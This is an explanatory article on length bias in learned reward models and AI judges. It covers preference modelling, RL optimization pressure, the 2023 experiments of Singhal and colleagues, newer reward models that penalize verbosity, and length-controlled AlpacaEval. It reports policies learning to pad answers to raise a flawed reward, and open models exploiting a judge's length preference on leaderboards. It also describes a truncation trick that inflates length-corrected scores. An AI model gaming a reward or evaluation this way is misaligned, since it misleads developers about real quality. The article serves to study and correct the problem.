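# Length bias in learned rewards and the design of length penalties

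## How response length enters a reward

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the number of tokens is usually not fixed in advance. Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. A reward has length bias if it depends on an answer's length even when quality stays the same. The bias can favour long answers or short ones.

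Training moves the policy toward whatever raises the score, so if padding raises it, the policy learns to pad, and the rising score looks like progress. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites reports of answers getting longer that go back to 2020, and remarks that most of this earlier work dismissed the growth as a side effect of the training algorithm. Some questions need long answers, so a change in length should be judged by whether the answers improved or only the score did.

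### Scores learned from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for measuring how helpful an answer is, so developers collect comparisons. A person, or another model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair.

A reward model condenses many such pairs into a function that gives any response a number. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects these scores to the raters' choices:

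$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

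The formula has no length term, so length enters only through r, which is a function of the whole text and can depend on any property of the text that helps predict the choices.

A judge is a language model instructed to pick the better of two responses or to grade a single response, without using a fitted score. Developers use judges to label preference pairs and to compare finished models. They usually summarize these comparisons with the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response to a fixed baseline's.

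Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 to the score for every token, whatever the token contributes. Adding 200 empty tokens, such as a restatement of the question and an offer of further help, to one of two equally good answers raises its score by 200 × 0.005 = 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the even comparison becomes a 73% preference for the padded answer. The same padding can hide a real defect by turning an answer's deserved 0.5 deficit into a 0.5 lead, which raises its predicted chance of winning from 38% to 62%. The bias is hard to notice when answers differ little in length, since ten extra tokens move an even comparison only to about 51%.

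### Three ways for length and quality to go together

Long answers often score higher, and Singhal and colleagues measured strong correlations between length and score in the reward models they trained. Such a correlation can mean different things.

Extra length may add needed content. A proof that lacks a step, for example, is shorter and worse than the complete proof. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate this effect in a judge. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which generally grows with length. With GPT-4 both writing and judging answers to a standard set of 805 instructions, detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers less often. When they replaced each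 ordinary answer with three copies of itself, which tripled the length without adding information, the win rate fell below 50%, so this judge was not simply favoring longer answers. But triple copying is a very crude kind of padding, and a judge that penalizes it may still reward filler that reads better.

How much content an answer needs also varies with the task. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that readers want different degrees of conciseness in summaries and creative writing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, but it grants that people often favour detailed responses and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. A correlation of exactly zero between reward and length is therefore a questionable target.

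In other data, length merely accompanies quality because of a confound, a third factor that influences both a property and the outcome, so that the two move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose careful writers check their facts and also write more, and raters choose their answers for the facts. The raters would like these answers just as much if the surplus words were cut and the facts kept. The prompt can also be a confound. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes preference data in these terms, with the prompt as context or confounder, the pair of responses as the treatment and the preference as the outcome. The user can be a confound too. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more than lay users do. A reward model trained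 on everyone's pooled choices could then reward detail as if all users liked it as much as the experts do.

The scorer may also reward length for its own sake, as in the 200-token example. Only this is length bias in the strict sense. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for it with grade-school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. Its standard is only that length should not affect the reward between equally correct answers, so that verbosity alone does not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect one. The results show bias in both directions. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored verbose answers higher, while state-of-the-art reward models could overcorrect and penalize them.

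### Why preference data cannot settle the matter

Collecting more preference pairs may not reveal which of these explanations holds. Suppose that in every collected response each further relevant point takes exactly 100 tokens. One reward function gives 0.5 per point regardless of length, and another gives 0.005 per token regardless of the number of points. Both assign the same score difference to every pair in the data, so they fit the raters' choices equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. They differ only on responses that depart from the pattern. For 200 extra tokens with no new point, the first function adds nothing and the second adds 1.0.

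Real correlations are weaker than that, which makes the problem difficult rather than impossible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with two other properties, truthfulness and instruction-following, in UltraFeedback, a public set of scored model responses. They defined a true reward that weighted the two properties by one quarter and three quarters, generated preference labels from it, and trained reward models on samples in which the properties were more or less correlated. At a training correlation of 0.6, the reward model picked the right response in 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation, but in only 59.7% of pairs where the correlation was reversed. At 0.9 the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs with the training correlation barely changed, so an ordinary test would give little sign of the problem. The two properties correlate at 0.63 in the full dataset, so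 the 0.6 case is close to what a developer would meet in practice. The experiment does not involve length, but the mechanism needs only two properties that tend to occur together, and length and completeness are an obvious candidate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list completeness and conciseness as an example, because answers that are both complete and succinct are rare.

A further obstacle is that length may play several of these roles at once. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe length as contributing to true quality directly, through comprehensiveness, and indirectly, through features that accompany it, such as hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They argue that preference data identify this causal structure only partially at best.

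Comparisons that deliberately separate length from content help, such as pairs that make the same points in different numbers of words, or pairs of equal length in which one response makes fewer points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such data through targeted interventions instead of relying on whatever pairs users happen to produce. These edits are hard to make because length can't vary freely while every other feature stays fixed. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks, and the same is true of bullet points and headings.

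### What optimization does to a small bias

The bias described so far skews only predictions about pairs of answers, but it has further effects once someone uses the score to choose answers or train a policy.

Best-of-N is the simplest such use. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose N is 16, the responses are equally good, and their lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. The winner is always the longest response, which is on average about 88 tokens longer than the mean. A bias of 0.00005 per token would produce the same winner as 0.005, because only the order of the scores matters. Differences in quality reduce the effect of length. If the quality part of the score has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to length, the bias of 0.005 makes the winner about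 21 tokens longer than the mean on average.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually put a limit on how far this may go. In the notation of Lamparth and colleagues, with R̃ for the learned reward, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

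Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, normally the policy before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. One reason to limit the difference is that a reward model learns from a finite set of texts. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model has to extrapolate as the policy moves away from those texts.

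The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing by β magnifies the bias. In the comparison of two equally good answers, 1.0 points of padding multiplied the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the same 1.0 points multiply the padded answer's probability, relative to the unpadded one, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Padded answers may still be uncommon, because the reference model may have given them a tiny probability to begin with. If the reference model's lengths again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and length is unrelated to everything else in the reward, the average answer at the optimum is longer by 0.005 × 50² / 0.1 = 125 tokens. With β = 1, it would be longer by 12.5 tokens. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum,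 so these numbers illustrate the pressure toward longer answers and are not forecasts.

Dividing the reward by β magnifies genuine quality as well as length bias, but the two effects need not cancel. The policy can pad its response to any prompt, whereas a better answer may require knowledge it lacks. A reward model's ranking accuracy also gives little assurance about the resulting policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

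### Rewards from checked answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Lambert treats this as a separate branch of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the simplest version, the model receives a single reward at the end of the response, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct solution therefore earns the same reward whether it is 300 tokens long or 3,000.

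A common algorithm for this setting is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, for the same prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the others. The result is the group advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With eight rollouts, two of them correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73, the incorrect ones about −0.58, and the update makes the former more likely and the latter less. If all eight are correct, no rollout stands out and the advantages are zero. Add even a tiny term for length to the reward, and the rollouts in that group differ again, now purely by length. Dividing by the standard deviation then blows the tiny differences up to ordinary size. (Some variants of GRPO leave the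 division out.)

The way the training loss averages over tokens can also make responses longer, independently of the reward. One standard form of the GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its length, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

In a learned reward, length is usually an unwanted signal, which developers try to detect and remove without also removing the reward for the content that comes with it. When the reward comes from checking the answer, it does not initially depend on length, but designers add a length term because each additional token of reasoning takes time and computation.

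## How reward models learn to favour length

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the apparent improvement from training on a learned reward was only an increase in length. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open language model that is long out of date, so their figures may not hold for current models. But because they intervened at each stage of training, their experiments still help show where the preference for length enters.

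### The experiments of 2023

The preferences came from three datasets. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, with the more upvoted answer labelled as preferred. Instead of using raters, RLCD had a language model write both responses in each of its 40,000 pairs, with instructions designed to make one worse.

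Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and computed the correlation between length and score, then averaged the correlations over prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Because each correlation compares responses to the same prompt, it can't arise merely from some questions needing longer answers than others.

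Next they trained policies on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The rewards rose too, and the question was how much they would have risen at constant length. To estimate this, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin:

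$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar R_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar R_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b, counting both models, and n is the total. If training only moved answers from short bins to long ones, the sum would be zero, even if the overall reward rose. Non-length gain made up 2% of the reward increase on WebGPT (0.02 of 0.82), 53% on Stack (0.48 of 0.89) and 27% on RLCD (0.25 of 0.94).

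The 2% figure for WebGPT rests on little data, because the answers had grown so much that few length bins contained responses from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with policies trained under a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The non-length share of the gain was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. The share on Stack may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

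Another experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1 and an answer half that length earns 0.5, regardless of content. Singhal and colleagues compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset, using AlpacaFarm, a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of its comparisons with the starting model, and the policy trained on the learned reward won 58%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

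The simulated annotators may simply like long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that would not explain all of the result. When they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas the policy trained on length won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Removing the KL penalty made the length-trained answers longer on WebGPT and RLCD (167 and 163 tokens) and cut the win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to gain length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, the improvement from rewarding length was partly accidental. The result mainly reflects badly on the learned rewards, since none of them clearly outperformed a token count.

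### Tracing the preference to its source

The growth in length could have come from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning that followed. Singhal and colleagues first tried to stop it during reinforcement learning, in four ways. One was the stronger KL penalty. Another was to rescale the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, a common way of stabilizing training. They also tried discarding outputs that exceeded a length threshold, and adding a penalty to the reward:

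$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

N was roughly the starting model's average answer length and σ the recent standard deviation of the reward, so an answer of length 2N lost one standard deviation. On RLCD the penalty reduced the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On the other two datasets the reward did not rise during training. Discarding long outputs worked only on WebGPT, where answers averaged 127 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Training succeeded on all three datasets with the stronger KL penalty and with the rescaling, with win rates between 41% and 49%.

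In every run that trained successfully, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under ordinary PPO. Length also still accounted for about the same share of the reward gain. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main source of the length bias.

The training data favour longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would agree with the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To test whether this imbalance fully explained the bias, the researchers dropped pairs until the preferred response was, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. They also tried keeping only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident, about half of the total. In a separate test, they added 25% more pairs, in which a response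 to the prompt counts as better than a response taken from a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and its within-prompt correlation between length and score.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
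| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the preference for length but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and less accurate than always choosing the longer answer. The smaller dataset may explain some of the lost accuracy, but the original model seems to have learned little besides length. On Stack, the balanced model kept an accuracy of 61.9% with almost no correlation with length, so a reward model can learn other features when the data contain them. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing only equalizes how often the longer response wins, so a reward model can still learn features that tend to make responses longer, such as extra detail, and that may be what happened here.

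Adding mismatched pairs cut the correlations with length without reducing accuracy, although the method doesn't target length. The added pairs train the reward model to favour responses that address the prompt. Plausibly, the model relies on length when it has few other signals of quality, so learning to use relevance makes length matter less.

The course of training supports this reading. Over several passes through the data, Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model learned very little from them. In most pairs with a large difference, raters had preferred the longer response. When the model strongly favoured the rejected response, that response was usually the longer one. Length is easy to detect, whereas the reasons for a rater's choice are often subtle,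 so a small set of easy pairs can dominate what the model learns.

This also explains how, in the WebGPT figures, raters could choose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time while the scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Correlation measures how consistently the score follows length, not how many points each extra token adds. A reward model that had learned only a faint preference for length would have a correlation of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 55.7% corresponds to a lead of only 0.23 points. Length can therefore dominate the reward even when raters care little about it, and later optimization can magnify even a small lead.

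Some smaller checks also suggest that the length bias comes from the preference data. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only marginally more accurate than the 7-billion one, so size was not the main obstacle. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened the answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. A reward model trained to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness had a within-prompt correlation between length and reward of about −0.3, and training on it did not make answers longer. The harmlessness data favour short answers because a refusal is short and usually harmless.

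Lower correlations between reward and length did not reliably produce better or shorter policies. On Stack, the policy trained on the balanced reward averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for the ordinary PPO policy. It won 57% of comparisons with the PPO policy. On RLCD, however, the policy trained on the balanced reward won only 44%. The mismatched pairs reduced RLCD's correlation to 0.43, but the policy's answers were longer than under the original reward, at 112 tokens.

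Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found weaker correlations on another dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. For reward models built on three different language models, the rank correlations between length and score were 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18. The corresponding policies' answers became 2%, 7% and 34% longer, so length increased most where the correlation was weakest. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to predict a policy's behaviour from its reward model's correlation.

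Shen and colleagues also trained models to summarize forum posts, where brevity is part of the task. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with a KL penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 gave the short summaries a win rate of 58% and the long ones 42%. The longer summaries were worse, but removing the penalty may have harmed them in ways other than adding length.

### Newer reward models and the opposite bias

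The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* shows how length bias in reward models has changed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each grade-school problem 100 times, which yielded a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct answer with more explanation and context, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

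| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, shows an almost pure length bias. It could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length and did well only when the correct answer was much longer, a pattern similar to what a program that counted words would produce.

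The four newer models are far better at recognizing a correct answer, but all of them did worse when the correct answer was verbose. One of them, Skywork's Llama version, led the RewardBench2 leaderboard when the paper appeared. The AllenAI model's 25-point drop means that on at least a quarter of the problems, it scored the concise correct answer above the incorrect one but failed to do so for the verbose version. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to leave out explanations even when they are sound.

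It is less clear how far this reversal extends. The same paper measured correlations between score and length within sets of 64 responses that a small language model had written to ordinary instructions. Only the AllenAI model's correlation was negative, at −0.06. The Skywork models' correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.13, and DeBERTa's was 0.17. On sampled solutions to mathematics problems, the correlations for all four newer models were within 0.03 of zero. So the newer models penalize solutions inflated to almost three times their length, but they don't generally score long answers lower. Part of the penalty might be deserved, since a model of that size could have introduced errors or clumsy prose while rewriting.

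*One Bias After Another* attributes the reversal to curated training data, intended to eliminate the preference for verbose responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how they prepared the data for the Skywork models. They began with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed before judging it. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the process concentrated on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs. One filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with both a reward model trained on the human-checked data and a second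 automatic check.

This helps explain why the old bias shrank. If reward models rely on length when they fail to learn the reasons for the labels, labels that reflect checked facts and working code should give them something better to learn. The checking itself seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' trial on part of the pipeline, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who followed the full protocol raised it by 3.2.

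The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, since none of the curation steps in the paper's main account balances the pairs by length. The reward model used as a filter may already have had a slight preference for short answers, and passed it on by discarding pairs that conflicted with it. Benchmark selection may also have contributed. *RewardBench* (2024), for years the standard test of reward models, was designed in response to the findings of Singhal and colleagues so that the preferred response is about as long as the rejected one or shorter. A reward model with a mild preference for brevity would score no worse on such a test and might score better, so developers who choose between versions by their scores could end up favouring it. Both explanations are conjecture. *One Bias After Another* does not test its own explanation either, as that would require training the same model with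 and without the curated data. Comparing the newer models with DeBERTa does not isolate the effect of curation, because DeBERTa differs from them in architecture and size as well as in its data.

Liu and colleagues also report results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of a better and a worse response, including how detailed and how heavily formatted they are. Skywork's Llama version chose the better response 97.0% of the time when that response had the more elaborate style, and 86.5% of the time when the worse response had it. For the smallest Qwen version, the figures were 90.3% and 54.8%. On this test, models from the same family still favour elaborate answers. This is compatible with the earlier result if formatting raises the reward while wordiness in a mathematics solution lowers it. Together, though, the two results make it difficult to say that curation simply pushed the models too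 far toward brevity.

### The objection that people prefer fuller answers

If people want fuller answers, a reward model should score them higher, and most of the 2023 experiments can't rule out this possibility. The correlations and the comparison within length bins show that reward rose with length, but not whether the added text was useful. The bin analysis counts both a needed explanation and a paragraph of filler as gains from length. Even the success of the length-only reward fits this possibility quite well, if the policy learned to be more descriptive and the annotators valued that.

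The balanced Stack reward is better evidence. It led to answers just over half as long as the ordinary policy's, and the simulated annotators preferred them, even though any bias towards length would have counted against the shorter answers. In this case, at least, much of the length that the original reward encouraged did not improve the answers. The opposite result on RLCD prevents a general conclusion.

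When people choose a longer response, it is hard to tell whether they prefer its length or its quality. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the response constructed to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time, and human annotators chose it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect either preference. A larger difference in word count did not make the annotators significantly more likely to choose the better response, which is some evidence against a simple preference for length. In a follow-up, the same annotators judged the pairs again after the researchers had reversed which response was longer. *JudgmentBench* cautions that even this doesn't isolate length bias, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a response to reach a word count can change its quality in other ways.

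Even if people really do prefer fuller answers, those answers may not be better. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning responses were systematically longer than the losing ones but no better on the criteria that matter for patient safety. A reward model fitted to those choices would predict them well and still steer a policy away from what patients need. A preference for longer answers is the strongest evidence of quality where the reader is the final authority on what a good answer is, and much weaker evidence where an answer can be wrong in a way the reader may not notice.

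The mathematics test is the only design here that doesn't depend on taste, because each answer is either correct or incorrect. A reader might reasonably find 477 words too many for a grade-school problem, but not so bad that an incorrect answer would be better. The test is therefore strong evidence against the newer models' penalty, and it would be stronger still if the public preferred fuller answers.

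It is less conclusive about the older bias. DeBERTa preferred the verbose answer, which was also correct, so its preference could be defended on the grounds that a fuller explanation deserves a higher score. A decisive test would pair a verbose incorrect answer with a concise correct one, but the set contains no verbose incorrect answers. DeBERTa's failure to tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length makes this defence implausible but does not quite refute it.

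For questions that have no checkable answer, the closest equivalent is to compare a response with two altered versions, one with filler added and one with needed content cut. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies these tests to AI judges. A scorer that responds only to length will favour the longer text in both comparisons, while one that responds to quality will favour it only when the shorter text is missing needed content. The same tests would work for reward models, provided that people who know the subject agree on what counts as filler.

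## Length bias in AI judges and length-controlled evaluation

Developers who compare finished models rarely have altered versions of each answer. They have a judge choose between the answers the models wrote, so a model can benefit from the judge's length bias by writing more. Evaluators can estimate how much length contributed to the result and subtract it, or compare answers of about the same length.

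### From single comparisons to a win rate

AlpacaEval is a widely used automatic benchmark of this kind. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these estimates is the model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo has served as both the baseline and the judge. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a 60% win rate into 40%. The benchmark randomizes the order of the answers in case the judge favours one position. It originally didn't correct for length, because its designers had found that human raters also tended to prefer longer answers.

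Averaging over 805 instructions reduces the judge's random errors, but not a consistent bias. Suppose the judge's preference for length adds 0.30 to a model's log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). A model whose answers are as good as the baseline's then scores 57.4% instead of 50%, however many instructions the benchmark has.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by changing only the prompt. They told several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. GPT-4 Preview, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% for an older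 GPT-4's ordinary answers. Some of the detailed answers may have deserved to win. But the models themselves hadn't changed, and people usually read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not prompts.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

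$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here m is the evaluated model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The model term is the difference in general strength. In the length term, ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the fitted strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length adds less. With φ = 0.39, an answer gains about 0.30 in log-odds if it is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's answer, and only about 0.38 if it is two standard deviations longer.

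The baseline may be better or worse at some tasks, such as coding, and the instruction term accounts for this. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values describe how strongly each model's results depend on it. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other parameters for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the older scores.

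The second step is to predict the results again with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{WinRate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

A model with a win rate of 60% has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the fitted length contribution is 0.30, removing it leaves 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%. On this estimate, most of the model's apparent lead over the baseline came from length. The real calculation works the same way but makes a prediction for each instruction and then averages the predictions, because log-odds and percentages are not proportional.

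The estimate of φ depends on whether a model wins more often on the instructions where its answers are longer relative to the baseline's. If all its answers were much longer than the baseline's, the length term would be almost constant, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. Because the regression mildly penalizes large values of φ, it would then attribute most of the effect to the model's strength.

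Dubois and colleagues added that penalty to block a form of cheating. A developer could keep only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The model would lose wherever its answer was short, so the regression would attribute those losses to length and predict wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, which is still more than three times the ordinary rate.

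### Tests of the correction

The table shows the win rates of five models under the three prompts. Each cell lists the ordinary win rate first, then the length-controlled one.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (older version) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
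| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The prompt now hardly affects Mixtral's score, while Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 still score about 12 points higher when prompted to be verbose instead of concise. Across models, the normalized standard deviation of the scores over the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. The remaining variation isn't necessarily an error, since a model told to be concise may leave out something the reader needed.

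The correction also rearranged the leaderboard. The older GPT-4 rose 20 places. A version of the open model Mistral, tuned on preference data and run with best-of-16 sampling, fell eight places, and its answers were more than twice as long as the older GPT-4's. Dubois and colleagues note that the biggest drops were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the hypothesis that these models had exploited the judge's bias.

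A score can become less sensitive to length without becoming more accurate, so Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, with and without length control, to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Over 38 models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is moderately strong evidence of improvement. The p-value was 0.07, and the correlation was already high because the models differed greatly in ability. The better match suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length by the Arena voters' standard. The corrected score may still have a length bias, because the voters have their own preference for length.

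Two simpler corrections did almost as well on this test. One computes the win rate separately for instructions where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then averages the two. Its correlation with the Arena was 0.95, but the truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, and the trick raised its score by only 3.6 points. Dubois and colleagues still chose the regression, partly because its result keeps the properties of a win rate and estimates a clearly defined quantity.

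### Desirability, information mass and matched references

Subtracting the effect of length makes most sense if the judge responds to length itself. Hu and colleagues argue that it mostly responds to information. They write their split of perceived quality Q into desirability D and information mass H as a sum, for a judge e, an answer z and an instruction x:

$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x)$$

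They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. To test the role of desirability, they prompted GPT-4 for answers with different faults while trying to keep the information mass constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic answers all won far less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers, as did verbose answers full of trivial and unrelated details. Prompts for logical or relevant answers raised the win rate, and a prompt for logic, relevance and detail together raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.2%.

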